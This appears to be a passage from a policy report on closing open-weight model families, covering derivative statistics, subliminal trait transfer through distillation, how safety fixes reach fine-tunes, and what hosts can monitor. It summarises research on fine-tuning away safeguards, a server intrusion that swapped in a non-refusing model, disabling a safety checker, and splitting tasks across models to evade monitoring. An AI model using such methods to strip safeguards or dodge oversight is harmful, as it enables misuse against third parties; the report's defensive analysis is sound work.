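*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models from November 2023 to March 2026. It counted derivatives using the base models that uploaders declared, and excluded those with five or fewer downloads and copies repackaged for personal computers. The table compares these figures for new derivatives with the dates when three model families closed a leading version.

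| Family | Closure | Share of new derivatives before | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | February 2024 | 57% in December 2023 | All European models together: 4% in February 2026 |
| Qwen | September 2025, when a closed Max model moved ahead of the open ones | 40% or more from May 2025 | 69% in February 2026 |
| Llama | April 2026 | 44% in August 2024, 11% in February 2026 | No later figure in the series |

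Llama lost three-quarters of its share before Meta closed anything. Lambert and Brand traced the shift to Alibaba's release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and found that Llama's adoption levelled off after Llama 4. Qwen also passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, at about 325 million each, and by March 2026 it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models, Meta's share of the text processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August. OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most-used open models each month, so the zero means that Meta had dropped out of that group, not that its models were unused. The decline may even have contributed to the closure, since a company gives up less by closing a family that developers are already leaving.

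Mistral's share of derivatives peaked two months before the company began selling Mistral Large as a closed service, so its decline does coincide with a closure. But Meta released Llama 3 that April, and Mistral continued to publish other models, so the figures don't show how much of the decline was due to the closure and how much to a strong new competitor.

Qwen's share rose after its best model became closed, and the rise seems to have lasted. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times the number for Llama. People added 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, while Alibaba was withholding several of its strongest models. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba went on publishing small models, which most people use. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of the downloads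 that Lambert and Brand tracked, and closing a model with a trillion weights has little effect on someone who fine-tunes one with 4 billion.

The totals vary by source. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months, Fortune (2026) reported. Its derivative count is about twice Hugging Face's. The trend in one source's counts over time is more informative than a comparison between sources.

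Old base models stay in circulation for years. Lambert and Brand listed the most downloaded models in each size class on 23 May 2026, six weeks after Muse Spark's release. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then almost two years old, led its class with 152 million downloads, and Llama 2 7B, almost three years old, had 31 million. No version of Llama 4 appeared in any of the top tens. These are totals since release, so they favour older models. But Llama was still the most downloaded Western family at the end of 2025 in Interconnects' analysis of recent months.

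Download counts are an unreliable measure of how many people use a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, counting each user at most once a day per model. Even so, models from before 2023 received a disproportionate number of downloads, which the researchers attributed to outdated software that fetches them automatically. The program vLLM, for example, downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run their tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore ignored downloads of any model more than a year old. This filter suits a study of which new models are popular, but it would exclude a hospital that still downloads an older model. Download counts can also understate use, because an organisation that downloads a model once and runs it for three years counts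 as a single download.

The way model families normally grow makes the effect of a closure even harder to see. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families grew in an S-shape, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If new Llama derivatives become less frequent during 2027, that could be the last part of the curve. A useful comparison would need monthly counts of new derivatives for Llama and for a family of similar age whose developer kept publishing successors.

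### Training an old fork on the new model's answers

Developers can still use a closed successor to change models built from its open predecessor. The maintainers of a Llama fork can send thousands of questions to Muse Spark, save the answers and train their fork to reproduce them. This form of distillation doesn't require Muse Spark's weights. The fork keeps its old architecture, but it may pick up some of the newer model's skills, style and mistakes.

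No one knows how common this is. Wei and colleagues' network has links for fine-tunes, adapters, quantised copies and merges, but none for a model that only supplied training data. A Llama fork trained on Muse Spark's answers would appear as an ordinary descendant of Llama. Lambert read the licence terms of Muse Spark Open as applying to the model's outputs as well as its derivatives, which leaves it unclear whether people can safely use the model to generate training data. He expected many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

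Maintainers can inspect the answers before training on them and remove anything false or dangerous, but this may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when that output never refers to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only numbers and separators, and trained a second model, the student, on them without showing it the instruction. They then asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each. Students trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers chose cats more often than before training. Cloud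 and colleagues had found the same with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and with Qwen2.5-7B. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts that traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning, and that they included misaligned behaviour as well as tastes in animals.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by a shared starting point, and a simplified version of their argument takes only a few lines. Let θ be the weights from which both models start, and let θ + Δ be the teacher's weights after a small change that gave it the trait. For any input, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between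 the student's step and the teacher's change is

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. To a first approximation, then, imitating the teacher on any input can move the student towards the teacher's change but not away from it. It makes no difference whether the input is about cats. If the student starts from other weights, the same Δ has no particular meaning for it, and the argument gives no reason to expect the trait to pass.

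Later experiments by Nief and colleagues complicate this account. They found that subliminal learning depended heavily on how they trained the student. A preference for cats transferred best with a rank-8 adapter, and a preference for eagles with a rank-64 adapter. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1 at all. It also depended on the instructions that precede a conversation. One Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training with Qwen's standard instructions and a rank-32 adapter, it named them 50.4% of the time with those instructions in place, but only 12.9% without them. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of low-rank adapters.

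Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) found the effect under wider conditions, including one where they trained all the weights. They worked mainly with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models whose training is fully documented, so they could choose teachers and students that shared some parts of their training history but not others. For each combination, they trained many students on numbers from a biased teacher and control students on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the target animal than every control was, and the median gain among those students.

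| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same Pythia starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

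A shared base is therefore unnecessary, but it makes the effect much stronger when the student is trained only on the teacher's numbers. When the student could instead learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs built on the same model. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. An outsider who pays for a hosted model normally receives its text and at most a few of its probabilities. The developer has all of them, so this result matters more for a company that distils its own closed model into an open one.

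Ordinary prose may transmit more of a teacher model's preferences than numbers do. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher with a preference for one animal paraphrased texts on other subjects. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of it. Tang and colleagues also cited two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. These experiments with prose are the closest match to what a fork's maintainers would do, since they would train on answers in ordinary language.

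Versions in the same model family do not always share a base. Llama 4 and Muse Spark have different architectures, so a Llama fork trained on Muse Spark's answers is one of the weaker, cross-model cases. But Meta built Muse Spark Open from a hosted version, probably Muse Spark 1.2, so if someone fine-tunes it on that version's answers, the teacher and student have the same base, the condition under which traits pass most easily. Muse Glimmer is far smaller than Muse Spark, so it cannot have started from the same weights unchanged, but Meta may have used the larger model's full probabilities when distilling it. Qwen's closed Max models are also much larger than the open Qwen models that most people fine-tune.

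Maintainers of a fork often can't check any of this, because a developer that closes a model seldom explains which weights it started from. Maintainers should inspect the data before training and test the fork afterward, using the same opening instructions that users will see. Nief and colleagues found that a trait that was obvious under one set of instructions could be almost invisible under another.

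These findings do not show that closed models are already passing dangerous traits to old forks. Most of the experiments involved a planted fondness for an animal, and many used models thousands of times smaller than Muse Spark Open. In the Pythia experiments, the strongest transfer between different models often came after such long training that the student's general language ability got worse, and a maintainer would probably notice that and stop training.

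### Whether forks return when the original reopens

Two software companies have gone through a similar cycle of closing and reopening. Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a search engine that other programs use, and Redis makes a database of the same name that keeps its data in memory for speed. Both restricted their licences because cloud companies were selling the software as a service, and both later offered an open-source licence again.

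Elastic announced in January 2021 that it would restrict its licence. Amazon forked the last version under the old licence to create OpenSearch, which had its first stable release that July. Elastic added an open-source licence, the AGPL, in August 2024. Redis restricted its licence in March 2024. About a week later the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced a fork called Valkey with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis added the AGPL in May 2025.

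Neither OpenSearch nor Valkey rejoined the project it had forked from. Amazon transferred OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, weeks after Elastic reopened, and the project released version 3.0 in May 2025. Valkey released version 9.0 in October 2025, five months after Redis reopened. Redis lifted its restriction after little more than a year, compared with more than three years for Elastic, but the quicker reversal did not lead Valkey to rejoin.

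The licences are part of the reason. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share its source code. OpenSearch and Valkey use more permissive licences, and if they copied AGPL code, they would have to pass that requirement on to their users. The companies behind the forks had also hired engineers and set up shared governance, and they had little reason to depend on a single company's decisions again.

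The comparison with AI models is weak in several ways. Elastic and Redis changed the conditions for using their new code, but anyone could still read it. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark, so outsiders couldn't inspect them. Software forks can also share individual fixes. In October 2025 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in code that Redis and Valkey had shared since before their split, and both projects could fix the same few lines. A fix to Muse Spark Open changes some of its 816 billion weights, and those changes can't be copied into a Llama fork with a different architecture.

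For the same reason, a Llama fork cannot rejoin Meta's line the way OpenSearch could in theory merge with Elasticsearch. Its maintainers would have to abandon the old weights and train Muse Spark Open on their own data. That could make a return more likely than it was in software, because their data works with any base model and they have less code of their own to give up. But they can move to Qwen just as easily. Also, no group of large companies with a stake in Llama took over its development the way Amazon and others did for OpenSearch and Valkey.

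A developer that returns to open releases can still attract new users, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Lambert and Brand compared each new model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had about twenty times as many downloads as that comparison model. By spring 2026, OpenAI's handful of open models had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's published models combined.

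## How safety fixes reach downstream copies

A developer that finds a safety flaw after release can issue a safety patch, which changes the model's weights or the system around them. The number of users the patch reaches depends on who runs each copy, and a fine-tuned or compressed copy may need its own patch.

### One flaw, two routes

Suppose a researcher finds that both the hosted Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open will answer a dangerous request written half in English and half in another language. Meta would have to distribute the fix for this hypothetical flaw by two existing routes.

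Meta could add a filter for such requests on its own servers within hours. It could then spend a few weeks training corrected weights, test them and replace the old ones. Every request would then go to the corrected model. Customers wouldn't have to do anything, and they couldn't decline the change.

A recent break-in shows how far one server-side change can reach, although this change made the model less safe. The break-in was at Prime Intellect, a company that runs open-weight models for customers. According to its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced a DeepSeek model on its servers with a copy altered to stop refusing. For about 53 hours, the altered copy handled every request that reached the affected machines. It refused 1 of 100 harmful prompts in one benchmark, while the original refused 98. It did as well as the original on two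 tests of ability, so a customer with ordinary requests would have had little reason to notice. The company contacted all the affected customers afterwards, which a developer can't do for everyone who downloaded its weights because it has no list of them.

To fix Muse Spark Open, Meta would post a corrected file. A hospital with its own adapter for the model would first have to hear about it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that software has app stores and automatic updaters, while language models have no established channel that pushes patches to users, and someone who runs a model offline may never learn that a patch exists. The hospital would then have to download about 1.6 terabytes, which takes more than three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Its adapter would still fit the corrected file, but the hospital would have to test the two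 together and perhaps retrain the adapter.

A hospital with a compressed copy also depends on whoever compresses the model. One such copy is *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, published by Unsloth, a company that specialises in making models smaller. If Meta corrected the original, Unsloth or someone else would have to compress the corrected version. A hosting company shortens the second route for its customers because it has to install the new file only once, but it also decides when to do so.

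Neither open nor closed release guarantees a good fix. According to Zingg and colleagues, a software patch usually changes a few lines of code, whereas light retraining of a language model often fails to remove a flaw and sometimes only hides it better. They argue that a developer can be certain a flaw is gone only after training the model again from scratch, and few developers will do that for each flaw. The host of a closed model can at least add a filter to an imperfectly fixed model and keep improving both the filter and the fix.

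People also have less reason to install a safety patch for a model than a security patch for other software. A company that patches its web server protects itself. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the victims are other people, and the person asking for the explanation will keep the unpatched version. Even if every careful user updates, that danger stays the same.

### Why a derivative needs its own fix

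A fine-tune starts as a copy of its parent, so it inherits the parent's flaws but doesn't receive later corrections to the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that hostile prompts designed against a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts designed against unrelated models do. An attacker can therefore develop prompts on the published base model and then use them against a private fine-tune, such as a hospital's.

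Fine-tuning can also weaken the safety training inherited from the parent model. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could make a model less safe. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, use this and similar results to argue that evaluating a base model's safety reveals little about the safety of its derivatives. Their conclusion is fair for deliberate tampering, but later work suggests that the damage from ordinary fine-tuning depends on the data.

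*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tested fine-tuning on 100 harmless questions and answers. The researchers rewrote each question in four ways, each more likely to make the model refuse than the last, and left the harmless answers unchanged. Fine-tuning on the original examples barely changed the model's harmfulness score, which went from 1.01 to 1.00. Fine-tuning on the rewrites raised it to 1.07 for the mildest version and to 2.03 for the version the model had initially refused 88% of the time, probably because each harmless answer to a suspicious-looking question trains the model to override its initial tendency to refuse. A hospital's notes about overdoses and stab wounds may be this kind of data, so fine-tuning on them could be unsafe even if every note is legitimate.

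Compression can erase most of a small correction. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) measures how much of a correction survives when someone trains it as an adapter, adds it to the model's weights and rounds the result to the precision of the published file. If a low-precision format can store 0.50 and 0.60 but nothing between them, a correction from 0.50 to 0.52 rounds back to 0.50. In the paper's case, 34% of the correction survived at 16 bits per weight. In Nvidia's compressed release of the same model, only 7% survived, and the parts stored in 4 bits did not change at all.

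The paper's remedy is to train the correction with the rounding included, so that training measures the model people will run. A maintainer can also keep the adapter as a separate file and apply it each time the model runs. Merging an official fix into a compressed copy may erase almost all of the fix, and checking only that the file loads would not reveal the loss.

### Restoring refusals in other people's fine-tunes

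If each derivative needs its own fix, the time and computing power required to make one matter a great deal. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) tests a patch that takes a minute or two to make on a single graphics processor and works on many fine-tunes of the same base model. The paper uses fifteen benchmarks to test the patch on eight public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B.

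To make the patch, they feed harmful and harmless prompts to the original model and record its internal state at the end of each prompt. In each layer they subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction v, which roughly marks how the model's state moves when it meets a harmful request. The patch then changes certain weight matrices W in the layer by

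ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The product vᵀW gives the part of the matrix's output that lies along v, and the patch adds λ times that part. In the main version for these small models, λ is 0.2, so the matrix pushes the state 20% more strongly along the harmful-request direction. The patch is an adapter with the smallest possible rank, r = 1, and a user can attach or remove it without any training.

The table gives average scores out of 100. A higher safety score means the model complied with fewer harmful requests, and a higher helpfulness score means it refused fewer harmless ones.

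| Lineage and measure | Original model | Derivatives before patching | Derivatives after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, helpfulness | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, safety | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, helpfulness | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |

The Llama derivatives lost about five points of safety on average, and the patch more than made up for it. One of the eight derivatives is the raw Llama-3.2-1B, the model from before Meta's instruction and safety training. Without it, the average loss is about three points. The Qwen derivatives lost nothing on average, but they varied widely. A coding model scored 13 points below the original, and a model for calling software functions scored 18 points above it. Because of this variation, anyone who downloads a fine-tune should test it individually.

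Three of the eight Llama derivatives got worse overall after the patch when Han and Takahashi also counted needless refusals, general knowledge and help with cyberattacks. In a smaller trial with derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose by 5.6 points but helpfulness fell by 7.6, a trade-off that a hospital might reasonably reject.

The study is also weak evidence for the size of the gains. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. Using a single judge could have turned the apparent safety gain into a loss. The test prompts also came from the same benchmarks as the prompts that produced the direction, and nobody tried to adapt an attack to the patched models. The study is still decent evidence that a patch that needs little compute can make fine-tunes safer.

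*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a similar repair, which writes the original model's refusal direction into the weights of a fine-tune. Both methods would still work after a developer closed the family, because they need only the old base model. But they would probably do little about the mixed-language flaw. If the old model doesn't detect that such a request is harmful, strengthening its response to harmful requests won't help. Fixing a flaw in the base model itself requires teaching it something new.

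### Transferring a fix by subtraction

Suppose that the developer has done this teaching and published a corrected version of the base. A holder can try to copy the correction into a fine-tune with simple arithmetic:

patched fine-tune = fine-tune + λ(patched base − original base)

The computer does this for each weight separately. If a weight is 0.50 in the original base, 0.47 in the patched base and 0.62 in the hospital's fine-tune, the correction is −0.03. With λ at 1, the hospital's new weight is 0.59. Raising or lowering λ scales the correction up or down. The method assumes that the developer's and the hospital's changes don't interfere with each other much, which is only approximately true.

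As with adapters, the architectures must match. The weights must also line up, because two models trained separately can use the same position in a matrix for different purposes. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) rearranges one model's weights to line up with the other's before transferring the fine-tuning, but it leaves small differences in architecture, such as an extra layer, to future work.

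The closest test of the formula measured ability, with fairly good results. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct for three languages, subtracted the original Llama 3.0 and added the difference to Llama 3.1. This is the same formula with its terms in a different order, Llama 3.1 as the patched base and λ set to 1. The table gives the models' scores on a multilingual test of general knowledge.

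| Language | Fine-tuned Llama 3.0 | Llama 3.1 alone | Llama 3.1 plus the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| Turkish | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |

The owner of the Malagasy or Sinhala model would have gained a few points without any training, and the owner of the Turkish model would have lost nothing. But the owner of the Sinhala model would have done slightly better by using Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning.

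The method fails when the two versions are far apart. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with snapshots of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its training. The final snapshot answered 65.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Adding the fine-tuning from the snapshot just before it raised this to 77.1%, while adding the fine-tuning from a very early snapshot cut it to 19.6%. A safety patch made by a short burst of extra training should change the weights much less than the step from Llama 3.0 to 3.1 did, which is encouraging, but none of these experiments measured refusals.

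The tests that did measure safety used a different subtraction. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, trained a copy of a model to be unsafe, subtracted it from the safe original and added the difference to fine-tuned models. They reported that harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models.

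*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) then tested this method, called RESTA, on models trained to behave harmfully. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 100 harmful examples, RESTA raised its share of safe answers from 18% to 99%. After the model was trained on 500 examples from another dataset, RESTA raised the share only from 10% to 15%, and after 1,000 examples from a third, it lowered the share slightly, from 11% to 8%.

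Li and colleagues got much better results by training the patch instead of subtracting. They alternated between corrupting the model a little further and adjusting the patch to restore its refusals, so that it would work on both lightly and heavily damaged copies. The trained patch produced 100% safe answers in all three of those cases and between 94% and 100% when the harmful data was mixed with ordinary tasks. They designed it for companies that fine-tune models for customers and keep the results on their own servers, where the company can apply the patch whether or not the customer wants it. A person who has downloaded the weights and trained them on harmful data can leave the patch out.

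Outsiders can't use the subtraction route when the successor is closed, because they no longer have the patched base to subtract from. If Meta had fixed the mixed-language flaw only in the hosted Muse Spark, someone with a Llama 4 fine-tune would have had the original base and the fine-tune but no corrected weights. Even stolen Muse Spark weights wouldn't have helped, because Muse Spark's architecture differs from Llama 4's.

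The developer could keep the successor closed and still publish a safety correction for the old base model, releasing only the correction as an adapter of a few gigabytes or less. This would take staff time on a product the developer had already replaced, and Meta had stopped updating Llama even before Muse Spark appeared. A promise to publish such corrections for a fixed period after a closure would help existing users more than a general promise to publish weights again someday.

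### Fixes outside the weights

A developer can also publish a separate filter model, which flags dangerous requests to another model and dangerous answers from it. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are examples. Because a filter works on text, it doesn't need to share an architecture with the model it guards. The hospital could put the same filter in front of a Llama 4 fine-tune, a compressed Qwen model or a hosted service, and replace the filter without retraining any of them. A company that has closed its main family could keep publishing filters for the old versions.

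A filter might be the hospital's quickest fix for the mixed-language flaw. The hospital would need the hardware to run a second model, and it would still have to test the filter on its own notes, since one built for public chatbots may block a proper question about a lethal dose. A filter also can't catch some flaws, such as the notes tool writing 50 milligrams where the doctor said 5, because the text looks harmless.

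Nobody can force someone with a local copy of a model to run a filter, and Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that access to a model's filters helps attackers get past them. An attacker who has downloaded a filter can test thousands of phrasings against it in private. Publishing filters can therefore help careful organisations, but it does very little to prevent determined misuse.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes a short learned prefix, placed before every request, that steers the model towards the behaviour of a safer reference model. The prefix adds 0.003% to the number of weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Training the prefix requires only the reference model's answers, so in principle outsiders could use a closed successor as the reference to train a prefix for the open model it replaced. The closed model's terms of use may forbid this, and each base model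 would need its own prefix.

### How many users a fix reaches

We can estimate the reach of a fix with a simple formula. Let h be the share of users whose model runs on a server where the operator applies the fix, and let u be the share of self-hosters who install it. Then

coverage = h + (1 − h)u

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of a model's users are on hosted services, so h = 0.4. Of the other 60%, half hear about the fix, half of those install it, and it still works after fine-tuning and compression in 80% of those installations. Then u = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, and coverage is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, or 52%.

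Suppose 40% of users use the hosted model and 60% run their own copies, and the developer ships the fix only in a closed successor. The hosted users get it automatically. If 10% of the self-hosters give up their own copies and move to the hosted model, the fix reaches 40% + (60% × 10%) = 46% of users.

The six-point gap comes entirely from the guess that fewer self-hosters will move to a hosted successor than would have installed a patch. The guess is plausible for organisations that self-host to keep data private, since moving would defeat the purpose. But a small company that found self-hosting a nuisance might adopt a hosted successor more easily than new weights. If 20% of self-hosters moved, the two policies would reach the same number of people.

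The calculation may overstate the closed successor's coverage, because it assumes that all hosted users get it. Many of them may be customers of independent hosting companies, which can't run a model whose weights they don't have. If only 25% of users are on the developer's own servers, another 15% are with independent hosts, and 10% of everyone outside the developer's servers switches to the successor, coverage falls to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, or 32.5%. A developer that closes a family should find out who hosts the old version before it assumes that hosted users will be safe.

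Coverage counts the users who have a fix but doesn't measure how much harm the fix prevents. With a flaw like the mixed-language one, the few people who want dangerous answers matter most, and almost none of them will install the fix while an unpatched copy is available. By contrast, users of a medical tool that invents doses want the fix, and each one who installs it makes some patients safer.

### What happened to WizardLM-2, Stable Diffusion and Gemma

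In three earlier cases, a company withdrew or replaced a model, but most of what it wanted people to stop using stayed available.

| Case | What the company changed | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Microsoft's team took down the weights | Copies that users had already downloaded and uploaded again |
| Stable Diffusion, November 2022 | Stability AI released version 2.0, trained on filtered images | Version 1.5 and its derivatives |
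| Gemma, autumn 2025 | Google removed the model from its AI Studio website | The API and the downloadable weights |

A Microsoft research team made the WizardLM-2 language models by fine-tuning other companies' open models, including Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. The team published weights on 15 April 2024 and removed them within about a day. It said it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output, and promised to re-release the models after testing them. Users had already copied the weights under a permissive licence, and they re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. No official re-release followed.

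In the formula, the withdrawal's coverage was nearly zero because there was no fix to install. People who already had the model learned that Microsoft hadn't tested it for toxicity, but never got test results or a corrected version. Microsoft might have helped them more by finishing the test and publishing the results, even if it kept the download page closed.

The image generator Stable Diffusion is a better test of whether people will move to a safer successor, because its successor was also open. Runway published version 1.5 in October 2022. A month later, Stability AI published version 2.0, which it had trained from scratch on images filtered to remove adult material. Version 2.0 also used a different component to interpret the user's text, so adapters made for 1.5 didn't work with it. Many users complained that 2.0 was worse at drawing people and imitating artists, and stayed with 1.5.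 Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1, about two weeks after releasing 2.0.

Many users stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 even after an open successor was available. Some wanted to make sexual images, while others had collected adapters for 1.5 or preferred its pictures. Publishing a safer version therefore isn't enough to get users to switch if it does less of what they want or breaks what they have built.

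Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open-weight model, came with a separate safety checker that blanked out images it classified as explicit, but users could switch it off by changing a line of code. When Runway deleted its official copy of 1.5 in August 2024, almost two years after publishing it, a mirror on Hugging Face took its place.

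Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, which people could also try on Google AI Studio, a website for developers. In October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had generated a false accusation of sexual misconduct against her. In response, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio. It said it had never meant the model to answer factual questions from the public, and that developers could still use it through the API.

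When Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, the change was server-side and took effect for every user there at once. Google did not change the weights, so downloaded copies and the API could still produce fabricated accusations. Removing the model from the website was a sensible response if the problem was that members of the public had mistaken a developer's tool for a reference work. It did not help people using apps that other companies had built on Gemma, who might not even know which model they were using.

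## What developers and researchers can monitor before and after a switch

Google could monitor how people used Gemma in AI Studio and through its API, but not how they used copies on other people's machines. Similarly, a developer can see less misuse after it opens a model family and more after it closes one.

### What a host can see and do

When a developer hosts a model, every request and answer passes through its servers, along with details of the account that sent the request. The developer can block a request, ban the account and search for other accounts that behave similarly to it.

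Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, the operator of more than 20 dating apps used about three false profiles for every real person, and Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages for the false profiles in two weeks. The operator's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. An investigator had to examine many conversations and accounts together to recognise the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed details to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the operator was using.

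A host can also study its banned users as a group. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The best single marker of a high-risk account was using Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, which only 54 accounts did. Anthropic then updated its automatic detectors to look for such behaviour. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. They could also study only the accounts that Anthropic had caught.

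A host with full records can still lose track of people. One hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, so the requests seemed to come from the keys' owners. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. Some operations use several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* describes criminals who split a job into harmless-looking pieces, send them to different models and assemble the results offline.

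Anthropic selected its most notable cases for its report and sells the service it was monitoring. The report is good evidence of what a host can find, but little evidence of how much a host misses.

### When another company runs the model

OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is hard to dispute.

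Some monitoring continues after a model's weights are published, because many people use open-weight models on a hosting company's servers. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that the host is often the developer itself. When another company hosts the model, that company decides how closely to monitor its use.

Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, runs models from many developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may check requests automatically and suspend customers who break the rules. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps flagged requests and answers for up to 30 days for further automated checks, but it exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from this. AWS gives no reason for the exemption, but a customer who disliked the checks could run gpt-oss elsewhere.

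Amazon does not share the stored requests with the models' developers. In an earlier version of the page, AWS said only that it might give developers anonymised totals from its detectors. Meta might learn from a host like this that suspicious requests to Muse Spark Open had doubled, but not who sent them or whether the same people had accounts with other hosts.

| Task | Model on the developer's servers | Model on another company's servers | Model on a user's own machine |
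|---|---|---|---|
| Read requests and answers | The developer | The host | The user |
| Connect accounts that belong to one operation | The developer | The host, among its own customers | Nobody |
| Block requests or ban a user | The developer | The host | Nobody |
| Count suspicious requests | The developer | The host, which may share totals | Nobody |

A cloud company that only rents out processors knows less about how a model is used than one that runs the model for its customers. The rental company could look for unusual patterns of computation, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that misuse probably wouldn't require enough extra computing to stand out. Requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities would help investigators, though critics have called this incompatible with privacy rules. Neither measure covers a computer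 in someone's office, so *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies would leave open-weight models ungoverned.

### Counting derivatives with safeguards removed

Developers and researchers can still look at the models people publish, but the Hugging Face tags that Laufer and colleagues used to build their family trees are optional, and nobody verifies them. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent.

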